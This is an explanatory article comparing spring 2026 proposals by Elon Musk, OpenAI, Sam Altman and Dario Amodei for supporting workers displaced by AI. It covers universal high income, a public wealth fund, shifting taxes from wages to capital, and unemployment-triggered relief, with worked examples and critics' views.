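# Musk's universal high income and the other AI income proposals of spring 2026

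## The spring 2026 proposals and the terms they use

Between January and June 2026, the heads of three American AI companies described how governments might support people whose work AI takes over. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI developer xAI, called for large federal checks under the name "universal high income". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said he would now rather give the public a share of ownership than pay everyone a basic income. OpenAI had proposed a national investment fund a few weeks earlier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, backed public relief that would grow as unemployment rises. All three sell the technology they expect to displace workers, and any tax on AI companies would fall partly on their own businesses.

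None of these proposals is draft legislation, and they vary widely in detail. Musk's is a two-sentence post on X, the social network he owns. OpenAI's is a 13-page paper, Altman's is a few remarks in an interview, and Amodei's is an essay that came with a separate policy document from his company.

### The order of events

The proposals came out over about four and a half months.

- **January 26.** Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of powerful AI. Its economic part calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, but has no plan for payments to individuals. The date comes from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.
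- **April 6.** OpenAI released its paper, presenting the contents on its website, in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as "early and exploratory" ideas. Altman told reporters much the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026): "Some will be good. Some will be bad."
- **April 17.** Musk posted his call for a universal high income shortly after midnight on a Friday, as Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reported.
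- **April 30.** Altman told *The Atlantic* that he had moved away from basic income. The Asia Business Daily gives this date, citing a Business Insider report of May 6.
- **June 10.** Amodei published a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released its policy framework for job losses with it. The company also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*.

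The order matters because the four proposals were made at different times and did not all answer the same question. When Musk posted, OpenAI's paper was eleven days old, Altman had not yet spoken to *The Atlantic*, and Amodei's detailed plan was almost eight weeks away. In April, Musk's proposal could be compared only with Amodei's January essay, in which Amodei calls for taxes but leaves open what the government should do with the money.

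### The premise they share

National income goes partly to workers, as pay and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital, mainly as profit, interest and rent. If a company buys AI to do what its employees used to do, money that went to the first group goes to the second. A small invented firm is enough to show the effect, including what happens to the federal payroll tax, which takes 15.3% of most wages to fund Social Security and part of Medicare:

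- Before: the firm pays ten employees $1,000,000 a year, and the government collects about $153,000 in payroll tax on those wages.
- After: the firm pays an AI supplier $400,000, its owners keep the other $600,000 as extra profit, and the payroll tax on those wages is gone.

Corporate tax recovers some of the lost revenue. The federal rate is 21%, so the firm could owe about $126,000 on its extra profit, and the supplier would owe tax on its own profit. But the ten employees had also been paying income tax, and shareholders owe nothing on a rising share price until they sell. When they do sell, the top federal rate on their capital gains is 20%, compared with 37% on labor income, as Axios noted in its account of the OpenAI paper.

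OpenAI makes this argument about the whole country. In a passage quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, the company warns that AI may expand profits and capital gains while the economy relies less on wages, which "could erode the tax base" behind Social Security, Medicaid, food assistance and housing aid. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to argue that effective tax rates on labor are well above those on capital, so the government would collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as more people needed support.

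Musk's post predicts unemployment caused by AI and a large increase in goods and services, but it does not mention taxes. According to The Asia Business Daily's summary, Altman is worried about inequality and the concentration of wealth. Both follow from income moving toward owners.

The premise and its tax arithmetic depend on a forecast that displaced workers will struggle to find comparable jobs. If the ten employees soon found other jobs at the same pay, their wages and payroll taxes would reappear elsewhere, and the country would have their new output on top of the old. Amodei accepts that people have always recovered from earlier shocks of this kind, but says he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. His reason is that AI can replace human thinking across many occupations at once, which leaves displaced workers fewer jobs to move into.

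### What the labor share shows so far

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports this Commerce Department figure and adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

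The share has moved in the direction the premise predicts, but that does not show that AI is the cause, and there are decent reasons to think that most of the decline has other origins. A February article in Fortune (2026) puts the share at 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, so most of the fall happened before companies made much use of today's AI. Corporate profits rose over the same period from 6% of gross domestic income to nearly 12%. GDN Online, reporting on a related statistic in August, listed weaker unions and globalization among the causes of the long decline.

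The labor share fell by 6.6 percentage points between 1980 and late 2025, or about 0.15 points a year on average, and then by 1.8 points in the following twelve months. AI could explain an acceleration of that size, but so could an ordinary boom in profits, since the labor share drops whenever other incomes grow faster than pay, even if nobody loses a job. Quarterly figures are also revised, and one year is a short period. Brookings, the Washington research institute, says some signs are emerging that AI has contributed to disappointing job numbers, but the matter is not yet clear.

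ITIF, a technology policy think tank, questions whether the number measures a loss to workers. It points out that gross domestic income includes "imputed" rent, the income homeowners would receive if they rented out the houses they live in. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68% and rental income by 92%. On this reading, part of the falling share reflects a housing shortage and has little to do with employers or AI. The point about what the statistic includes is fair, but it doesn't explain why the profit share has doubled since 1980.

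A second official figure often appears next to the first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* measures workers' compensation as a percentage of output rather than of gross domestic income. The two series are at different levels, so subtracting one from the other produces a fall that never happened. Both were at record lows in 2026.

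The cause of the shift in income may matter less for tax policy than it seems. A September article in Fortune (2026) observed that if the gains from growth go increasingly to the owners of data centers and their shareholders, the economy can get richer while the tax base grows much more slowly. That would be true whatever caused the shift. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to pay only people put out of work by AI, because someone has to decide who qualifies.

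### The main terms

**Universal basic income**, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, meant to cover basic needs. Recipients do not have to work or look for work, and there is no means test (a check on income or savings). Musk's term, universal high income, keeps the word "universal", but he promises a high standard of living rather than a basic one. He has not named a sum, so it is impossible to say how large a payment would have to be to count as high rather than basic.

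**Universal basic capital** gives each person assets that produce income, such as shares, instead of cash or alongside it. Someone with $20,000 in a stock fund that returns an average of 5% a year would earn about $1,000 a year and own an asset that can rise or fall in value. The capital accounts in Anthropic's framework are one version. The federal government already has accounts for children that receive money at birth, and Anthropic wants to extend them in stages to all working-age adults. Policy writers call such schemes "pre-distributive" because people receive a share of ownership before the profits arrive, rather than money the government collects by taxing those profits.

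A **sovereign wealth fund** is a state-owned investment fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names Norway's Government Pension Fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund as models to study. Both grew out of oil money. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway uses its fund to support the government budget and makes no payments to individual citizens. OpenAI's public wealth fund would resemble Alaska's, with returns going directly to citizens.

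**Wage insurance** is narrower than any of these. It helps people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one by covering part of the difference for a limited time. If a worker goes from $70,000 a year to $50,000 and the scheme covers half the gap, it pays $10,000 a year until the worker reaches the time limit or a cap on the total. A worker who finds no job receives nothing from wage insurance and has to rely on unemployment benefits.

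### Four questions to ask of any plan

These proposals partly address different questions, though much of the public argument treats them as rivals. Four questions are enough to distinguish them.

A proposal might give people cash or a share in a fund. People can use cash right away, for example to pay this month's rent. A share in a fund may be worth more in the end, but somebody has to decide how much of it people may spend and when. Whatever the form, a proposal is hard to judge if it doesn't give an amount.

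News reports of Musk's post differ on who would qualify for the payments. The Washington Times (2026) described payments to Americans displaced by AI, whereas eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described recurring checks to every citizen. The post itself, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), supports both readings, since it uses the word "universal" but also presents the checks as a remedy for unemployment. Paying every citizen would cost many times as much as paying only displaced workers.

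Those who might pay for these proposals include workers, shareholders, AI companies, consumers and, if the government borrows, future taxpayers. OpenAI's paper proposes higher taxes on capital, but mainly to keep existing programs such as Social Security solvent. The Decoder noted that the paper does not settle how to finance the new fund, and the wording quoted by Futurism leaves policymakers and AI companies to "determine how to best seed the fund".

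*What starts the payments?* A plan can begin on a fixed date or wait for a trigger, such as a given rate of unemployment. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because it is widely understood and regularly measured. Anthropic concedes that pay and security may get worse even while people keep their jobs, so it tells governments to watch wages and the labor share as well.

The table gives each proposer's answers. From OpenAI's paper, it includes only the fund and omits the separate ideas for existing safety nets. It treats Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's framework as one proposal. "Blank" means the proposer gave no answer, which is easier to excuse in a two-sentence post or an interview than in a policy paper.

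| Proposal | What people receive | Who qualifies | Who pays | What starts the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 17 | Federal checks; amount blank | Blank: "universal", but offered as a remedy for unemployment | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI, April 6 | Returns from a public wealth fund; amount blank | Every citizen | Blank: left to policymakers and AI companies | Blank |
| Altman, April 30 | A stake in AI, as shares, computing capacity or something similar; size blank | The public; detailed rules blank | Blank | Blank |
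| Amodei and Anthropic, June 10 | Capital accounts and wage insurance, then longer unemployment benefits, then possibly a UBI; amounts blank | Mainly displaced workers at first, later a large part of the workforce | Government; possibly taxes on AI companies or capital gains for long-term support; rates blank | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, then above historical peaks |

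## Musk's proposal for federal checks

Musk made his whole proposal in two sentences on April 17. "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government," he wrote, "is the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI." He predicted that AI and robotics would "produce goods & services far in excess of the increase in the money supply" and concluded that "there will not be inflation." The post had more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times, and Musk pinned it to the top of his account.

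In the first sentence, Musk recommends federal checks over every other response to AI unemployment, without naming alternatives such as retraining or wage insurance. The second sentence is a forecast, and the recommendation relies on it. If the money supply grew faster than output, large checks would push prices up and recipients would lose part of their gain. Many economists reject the forecast. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who studies basic income, calls it possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in his reply to Musk, *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

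### Penthouses and other replies

Some readers asked how everyone could afford luxuries such as a penthouse. Musk answered, in a reply that eWeek reproduced, that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" implies an economy at least a thousand times as large as today's. Growing that much would take about 234 years at 3% a year. Doing it in twenty years would require growth of about 41% a year, and doing it in ten would require the economy to double every year.

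Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objected that if everyone gets a large check, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools". Robots could build many apartments, so his objection is weaker for housing than for things in fixed supply, such as land in a city center or places at the most sought-after school. Giving everyone more income would mostly raise the price of those things.

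Fox Business collected two more reactions. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, and wrote that Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". But Sanyal cannot know that without knowing the size of the checks. Andrew Yang, who made basic income the center of his 2020 presidential campaign, wrote that AI would end up funding a universal income and that the country should make it happen "ASAP".

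### What Musk has left open

The gaps in Musk's April post were harder to excuse by July, when he gave a 90-minute interview and again called for the government to send people checks. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes the interview. In *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, Barrington (2026) reviewed his remarks and found no dollar amount, eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or bill.

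Musk's later wording suggests that everybody would get a check. In June he wrote of sending money "directly to the people", and in July he wanted the Treasury to "issue people checks". Neither phrase mentions losing a job. But he has not withdrawn his April wording, which described the checks as a remedy for unemployment, and he has not said whether someone who still earns $200,000 a year would get one.

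Musk has given dates for the abundance he expects but not for the first payment. The Treasury could not set a date on its own, because Congress has to authorize federal spending. In June, the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* reported that the payments were "nowhere on any legislative calendar in Washington".

In the July interview, Musk partly explained how the checks would be funded. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, objected that printing large amounts of money usually causes inflation. Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* quotes Musk's reply that if output rises dramatically, "you can create money in the database". Taken literally, this means the government would pay for the checks with newly created money. No one would owe extra tax, but people would bear the cost through higher prices unless output grew as fast as Musk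 predicts. The plan would also need the involvement of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, or a change in the law, because the Treasury normally pays its bills from taxes and borrowing.

Musk also told The Economist that he is fine with paying "trillions in tax", but he did not propose a tax or say which one he had in mind. According to Fortune (2026), he had argued against a tax on billionaires in March on the grounds that it would not solve the national debt. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that tax for redistribution, so it is unclear from Musk's argument whether he would accept a tax to pay for checks.

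An earlier plan for checks, which Musk did not devise, specified an amount, a group of recipients and a source of money, all of which the 2026 proposal lacks. In early 2025 Musk was the public face of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. That February, Trump said he was considering returning 20% of DOGE's savings to Americans. Barrington describes the version in circulation as promising up to $5,000 to each tax-paying household if DOGE saved its original target of $2 trillion. A fifth of that is $400 billion, enough for 80 million payments of $5,000. Musk said he would check with the president, and the plan never became law. The payments would have been a rebate that depended on the government spending less, whereas the 2026 checks would be new spending.

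### From basic income to high income

Musk has talked about payments of this kind since at least February 2017, when he said at the World Government Summit in Dubai that automation would probably make some form of universal basic income necessary. He already expected automation to bring abundance and make most things very cheap.

By November 2023, Musk had changed "universal basic income" to "universal high income". In a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, he predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal high income, according to Hilotin's Gulf News article *Elon Musk*. Kanchwala writes in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that Musk did not explain how a high income differs from a basic one.

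In late 2025 Musk put a timeframe on his forecasts, saying that AI and robotics would bring people to "the point where working is optional" in less than 20 years and perhaps in 10 or 15. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes the passage. Around the same time the investor Ray Dalio announced a donation to Trump Accounts, the new federal investment accounts for children, following a gift from Michael and Susan Dell. Musk called the Dells' gift "a nice gesture" but said there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money". FAIRtax's *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* reports the exchange.

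In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to pensions, telling listeners of the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* not to worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter". Saving would be irrelevant, he said, "if any of the things that we've said are true". If the forecast is wrong, people who followed his advice will be poor in old age, which is a much worse outcome than having saved unnecessarily.

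Musk has used "universal high income" in two senses. In 2023 and 2025 he was predicting that everyone would be well off. He named no policy that would bring this about, and a reader could take him to mean that goods would become very cheap. In his April 2026 post he meant checks from the federal government, which somebody would have to legislate and administer. A person can believe the prediction and reject the policy. If machines make nearly everything almost free, large checks may be unnecessary. Musk himself suspects that money will lose its importance, and in July he asked what people would need it for once robots and AI provide more than anyone could consume. The checks would therefore be most useful in an intermediate period, when many people have lost their wages but still have to pay for things.

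### The case for the checks

The strongest part of Musk's case is that payments become easier to fund as the economy grows. If an economy produces $100,000 worth of goods and services per person each year, giving everyone $50,000 would take half of all output, which would require enormous taxes and fierce political fights. If output per person rose to $1 million, the same payment would take 5%. At a thousand times the original output, it would take 0.05%, and hardly anyone would notice the cost.

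This works as long as "high" means high by today's standards. If people instead judge their income against what others have, the payment has to rise with the economy. To keep it at half of average output, the government has to redirect half of all output, however rich the country becomes. Musk's penthouse reply suggests he means today's standards, since a penthouse is what a rich person has now.

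Another argument for cash is that it lets recipients decide how to use it. Musk has not developed this argument, but his preference for sending money "directly" suggests it. One family might spend a check on child care and another on moving to a town with more jobs, and no official needs to know which is better. A retraining program depends on somebody guessing which jobs will still exist in five years, and the faster AI changes work, the worse those guesses are likely to be. If everyone received a check, the government also wouldn't have to decide whether a particular worker lost a job because of AI or an ordinary recession, as it would if only displaced workers qualified.

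Musk offered the checks when Beddoes asked how societies would get through the transition without job losses, wider inequality and political instability. But he thinks they would be affordable because of an abundance that, by his own account, is years away. If AI puts millions of people out of work while output is only 10% or 20% higher, the $50,000 in the example would still take more than 40% of output. The Miami Herald article makes a similar point, that the machines would take jobs first and the checks would arrive "a long way behind".

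How long that gap might last depends on how much AI raises output. Kanchwala cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 1% to the economy by 2035. Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over only a small share of work tasks, and his estimate looks too low for the systems that companies use now. But generous checks for everyone would still be expensive over most of the range between a 1% increase and a thousandfold one.

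### Musk's worry about meaning

Musk said in Dubai in 2017 that the loss of meaning would be a much harder problem than the loss of income, because many people get their sense of purpose from their jobs and may feel useless if nobody needs their labor. In 2023 he told Sunak that finding meaning would be one of the challenges of a future in which AI can do everything.

Musk has sometimes been less worried about meaning. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he compared work to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people enjoy even though buying them in a store is easier. The comparison fits people who choose to stop working better than people who lose their jobs. Semafor responded more hopefully to the April proposal, arguing that people have always found new things to do and value when technology changed. That argument would ease Musk's worry about meaning, but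 it also casts some doubt on his forecast, since people often pay one another for the new things they value.

Musk told The Economist that he can go from "exhilaration to terror" about AI within a single day, and that for now he has decided to look on the bright side.

### Treasury payments instead of public stakes

In June, Musk had to compare his idea with a specific alternative. Politicians were discussing whether the government should hold shares in AI companies. Under one plan, linked to both Trump and OpenAI, companies would voluntarily donate a small stake, which some in the industry put at 1% to 5% (Fortune, June 2026). The donated shares would help start OpenAI's public wealth fund.

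Musk disagreed in a post on June 21: "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (The American Bazaar, 2026). He argued that in an economy run by AI, "we will desperately be fighting deflation", a general fall in prices. He did not explain what is wrong with public stakes.

In April, Musk argued that large checks would be harmless because output would keep up with the new money. By June, he presented them as useful even apart from unemployment, since a country with falling prices may need more spending. Falling prices can do damage because people put off purchases while they wait for lower prices, and borrowers repay old debts with dollars that have become harder to earn. If Musk is right about deflation, the government would have a reason to send checks even to people who still have jobs.

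### "Jobs have always changed"

On September 29, after Trump's lunch with technology executives, Musk stood beside him outside the White House and told reporters that an age of abundance with universal high income was "by FAR the most likely outcome". He said robots and superintelligence could give everyone better medical care than anyone present had. A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." Stanciuc (2026) reports the exchange in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*.

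As an example, he said that "computer" was once a job title, and that whole buildings of people calculated bank interest by hand until machines took over. He said nobody wants that work back. Citing the president, he also said that unemployment had not risen and demand for workers was strong.

This is hard to reconcile with what he had said two months earlier, in July, when he expected AI and robots to take over most digital and physical jobs and make human work optional. The two positions are compatible if he meant different periods. Hilotin reads him as saying that work will change and demand for people will stay strong during the transition, with the larger disruption coming later. But the human computers are a poor example of that later disruption. They could move to other work because the machines that replaced them could do little except calculate. If AI and robots can do most jobs,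 displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move to, which is also why Amodei doubts that this shock will resemble earlier ones.

If Musk's September account is right for the next several years, federal checks would have little AI unemployment to address yet. That does not refute the April proposal, but it makes the proposal's lack of a start date more important.

### One SpaceX share for every child

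On October 19, Musk also promised that in 2027 he would give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America", and wrote that this would be "the first of many". SpaceX went public in June and now includes xAI, so each child would own a very small part of an AI company.

Musk's promised gift of one SpaceX share to every child in America would be worth about $10.5 billion, according to Burleigh's *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares* (2026). That estimate assumes roughly 72 million children and the share price at the time, $146.03. The gift would take 1.5% of the 4.8 billion shares Musk owned. Musk did not set an age limit or explain how or when he would hand out the shares, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026).

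The promise came a day after Anthropic announced a "Public Benefit Fund" that would hold 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval. Musk advised the company to give the shares "directly to the public". His June post showed a similar preference for direct distribution. Both times he wanted to bypass an institution that would hold assets on the public's behalf, the government in June and a company's fund in October. Under the share plan, a family that could sell its share at once would have something close to cash.

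The gift of SpaceX shares fits his stated preference for cash much less well. In June he chose Treasury payments over ownership of AI companies, but in October he offered ownership. A Forbes story, summarized in MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares* (2026), called the gift a step toward universal basic capital. Musk's promise of an investment for children is also hard to reconcile with his reply to Dalio, less than a year earlier, that they would have no need for savings. He may have changed his mind, or he may simply see the shares as a nice gesture alongside cash payments.

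We can learn little from the gift about how federal checks would work, because it is private and tiny by comparison. One share is worth about a seventh of the $1,000 that the government contributes to a Trump Account. Its owner would have almost no say in the company, since Musk controlled more than 80% of the votes as of July. The gift is also unrelated to unemployment. A 50-year-old without children who loses a job to AI would receive nothing.

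## OpenAI's public wealth fund and tax proposals

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on April 6. The paper contains 20 ideas, which the company listed in a newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Several could help the childless 50-year-old who would get nothing from Musk's SpaceX shares. Eleven of the ideas, under the heading "Building an Open Economy", concern work, taxes, benefits and access to AI. The other nine concern safety and include audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting AI failures to the authorities, and plans for limiting the harm from an AI system that escapes control.

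"Industrial policy" usually means government support for chosen industries. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, for almost anything a government might do to prepare for superintelligence (AI that outperforms the smartest humans). The company accepts that the case for leaving markets alone is strong "in normal times", but argues that AI will create risks that existing institutions cannot handle.

Four of the ideas directly address who gets the money from AI: the public wealth fund, a change in what the government taxes, safety nets that expand in a crisis, and "efficiency dividends" from employers. OpenAI also suggests small grants for workers who start businesses with AI, a benefit for people who care for family members, and health and retirement benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs.

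### The public wealth fund

OpenAI wants the fund to reach people who own no shares. Rising share prices do little for most Americans, because the richest 10% hold 93% of all equities (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*).

The paper leaves the fund's financing open. The Next Web (2026) reported that contributions from AI companies would partly seed the fund, but in the passage that Gardels reproduces, the companies only help to decide how to seed it. Norway and Alaska could put oil revenue into their funds, but the US government runs a deficit, and economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to invest, as Prospect points out. Borrowing to buy shares would make money for taxpayers if the shares returned more than the interest on the debt, and lose money if they returned less. Donated shares would avoid the need to borrow, as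 would the annual tax payable in shares that Altman has proposed elsewhere.

The fund would buy "diversified, long-term assets" in both AI companies and the much larger set of businesses that use AI. It makes sense to include the second group. When the earlier hypothetical firm replaced its ten employees, the AI supplier received $400,000 a year and the firm's shareholders kept $600,000. A fund that held only AI developers would have missed the $600,000. The disadvantage is that a broad fund would behave much like an ordinary stock index fund, rising and falling with interest rates and oil prices as well as with AI.

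OpenAI writes that the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", regardless of their wealth. That wording would also let a future government reinvest the returns or spend them on something else. Even if payments were guaranteed, a new fund would have little to hand out. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $25 in assets for every dollar it sent to citizens.

### Moving taxes from wages to capital

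Of the 15.3% payroll tax on most wages, 12.4 percentage points go to Social Security. The program was short of money before AI became a concern. In February the Congressional Budget Office projected that the trust fund for retirees and survivors would run out of money by 2032, InvestmentNews reported. After that, unless Congress changed the law, the program could pay out only what it collected, so a fall in taxed wages would soon reduce pensions.

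Medicaid, which covers health care for people on low incomes, depends on wages less directly. It is funded by general federal and state revenue, much of which comes from income tax on wages. Mass layoffs would reduce this revenue while making more people eligible for Medicaid. Food assistance has the same problem.

OpenAI's remedy is to rely more on what it calls "capital-based revenues". Axios quotes the options, which would affect the invented firm in different ways:

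- **Corporate income.** The government would take more of the firm's extra $600,000 profit. Replacing the $153,000 of lost payroll tax from that profit alone would require a rate of 25.5%, even if none of the money went to the general budget, where corporate tax goes now.
- **Capital gains "at the top".** Wealthy shareholders would pay more when they sold their shares, possibly many years later.
- **"Sustained AI-driven returns".** This probably means unusually high profits that last for years. OpenAI does not explain how a tax office would separate profit due to AI from profit due to good management or a lack of competitors.
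- **Automated labor.** The firm would pay for using AI to do work, perhaps even in a year when it made a loss. Newspapers call this a robot tax.

These taxes would help Social Security only if Congress also moved the new revenue into the program, which gets most of its income from the payroll tax.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presents the tax change as fiscally necessary as well as fair. Whether it is necessary depends on how fast AI displaces workers. As Axios observed, the plan would invert the current tax code, and it assumes that productivity will grow uncomfortably fast rather than too slowly. If displacement is slow, heavier taxes on investment and automation could hold back the growth that the fund and the safety net would need.

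OpenAI would combine the tax increases with "wage-linked incentives" for firms to keep and retrain their workers, according to CFO Dive. The model is the existing tax credit for research and development. A 10% credit on wages would be worth $100,000 a year to the hypothetical firm if it kept all ten employees. But the government would also be paying for many jobs that were never in danger, and the credits would use up some of the revenue from the new taxes.

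### Safety nets that expand automatically

OpenAI first wants existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, to work properly when large numbers of people need them at once. It then proposes extra support that would start without a new vote in Congress. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes the passages that set out this sequence.

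The government would measure in real time how AI affects jobs, wages and job quality. Lawmakers would set thresholds in advance, and when the figures exceeded one, people would get "temporary, expanded safety nets", which could include longer or more flexible unemployment benefits, cash, wage insurance and training vouchers. Congress would debate eligibility before an emergency, when it has time, and workers would know what to expect.

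If AI eliminated 100,000 jobs in insurance claims, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.06 percentage points, based on a labor force of about 170 million. That is too small to trigger anything, so OpenAI wants "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement" as well as the national rate. These would detect the losses in insurance claims, but they are harder to build because somebody has to decide where one industry ends and another begins. OpenAI names no threshold for any of these measures, while Anthropic's framework, published two months later, gives rough unemployment rates.

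### Efficiency dividends from employers

Employers, not the public wealth fund, would pay the "efficiency dividend" by turning some of what they save through AI into larger retirement contributions, better health coverage, higher pay or shorter hours. The version that received the most press attention is a trial of a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay" (quoted by NDTV). Employers would have to keep output and service at the same level during the trial. If it worked, they could make the shorter week permanent or let workers save up the hours as paid leave.

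To produce 40 hours' worth of output in 32 hours, each worker must get 25% more done per hour. If AI makes everyone 25% more productive at the firm with ten employees and a $1,000,000 payroll, the owners can either give everyone Fridays off and save nothing, or lay off two people, keep the other eight on a full week, and save $200,000 a year with the same output.

Many owners would choose the layoffs. OpenAI recognises this problem, since it asks governments to "incentivise" employers and unions to run the trials, but it doesn't say how. In this example, the incentive would have to be worth close to $200,000 a year, unless a union could bargain for the shorter week or the owners valued keeping their staff.

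### One worker under the four ideas

Suppose the 50-year-old processes insurance claims for $70,000 a year, and her employer buys an AI system that can do half of her work. If the employer pays an efficiency dividend, she might get a day off each week at full pay. A year later, the system can do nearly all of the work, and the company closes her department. She loses the dividend along with her job, so the idea cannot help people once AI has replaced them.

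She then claims ordinary unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states and would probably replace less than half of her pay. Any further help depends on the thresholds. She may get longer benefits and a training voucher if claims departments are closing across the country and the government tracks her industry. If her department is one of the first to close, she may get neither, even though her loss is just as large.

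After eight months she takes a job at $50,000. Her pay has fallen by as much as in the earlier wage insurance example, so a scheme on the same terms would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time.

The tax proposals would not send her a check, but they could protect her pension. She and her old employer together paid $8,680 a year into Social Security. At her new salary, the combined contribution is $6,200, and the taxes on capital would have to make up the $2,480 difference. But those taxes would not change her earnings record. Social Security bases a pension on a person's 35 highest-earning years, after adjusting most of them for wage growth, so a low-paid decade in her fifties could reduce her pension even if the program had plenty of money.

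The wealth fund is meant to give everyone a stake, so it would pay her the same as a surgeon who never lost a day's work, and her layoff would not change the payment. If the government had set the fund up only recently, her payment might not cover a week's groceries. The fund would be more useful to someone who is now 20, if AI makes ownership steadily more valuable over the next few decades.

### The missing figures

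OpenAI gives no tax rates, thresholds, timetable or target size for the fund. It also doesn't explain who would manage the fund or vote its shares. OpenAI could have offered a range or worked through one example, though nobody should expect a finished bill from an AI developer.

OpenAI does not say what it would contribute itself, which is the most conspicuous omission. Congress would have to set the tax rates, but the company could have said in April what it was willing to give. It also does not state its effective tax rate.

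The choice of tax would affect OpenAI and its owners. Prospect writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to turn a profit. A company with no taxable profit owes no corporate income tax, so a higher corporate rate might cost OpenAI nothing for years. A tax on automated labor could raise the price of its products immediately, and a gift of shares would reduce what its current owners hold. OpenAI listed several kinds of tax without choosing among them, and so avoided saying how much of the burden it would accept.

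### "Regulatory nihilism" and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI compares the coming change to industrialization, after which the Progressive Era and the New Deal produced labor protections, safety standards and public safety nets. The company argues that incremental policy updates will not be enough this time either, and it wants others to "refine, challenge, or choose among" its ideas through the democratic process. According to Quartz, Chris Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs team, told Bloomberg that the policy debate must be "as transformative" as the technology. OpenAI also acknowledges in the paper that the gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

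Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did not accept that the paper was a serious start. He said that changes this large need heavy political work and are "not just going to emerge as an organic alternative". He read the paper as public relations "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", since a company can point to a grand future settlement while it resists the rules that legislators are proposing now. He would have preferred the AI industry to put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. Goldman (2026) reports his comments in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

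Some evidence supports his suspicion. Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, has lobbied against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Its biggest donor is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI raised this with Goldman and hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

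But Calvin also called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier documents and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reporting. "Nihilism" is too strong a word for that half of the paper, which endorses auditing some models before and after release. Leicht's complaint fits the economic half better, because taxes on capital and a national fund would need years of work in Congress, and the paper does not commit OpenAI to any of that work.

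Lucia Velasco, a senior economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, was more sympathetic. She agreed with OpenAI that governments are behind, and that most of them treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural change in the economy. But she told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", and that its proposals favor an environment that leaves it a great deal of freedom. Although she did not think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, she wanted to make sure that OpenAI does not decide the outcome of the discussion it started.

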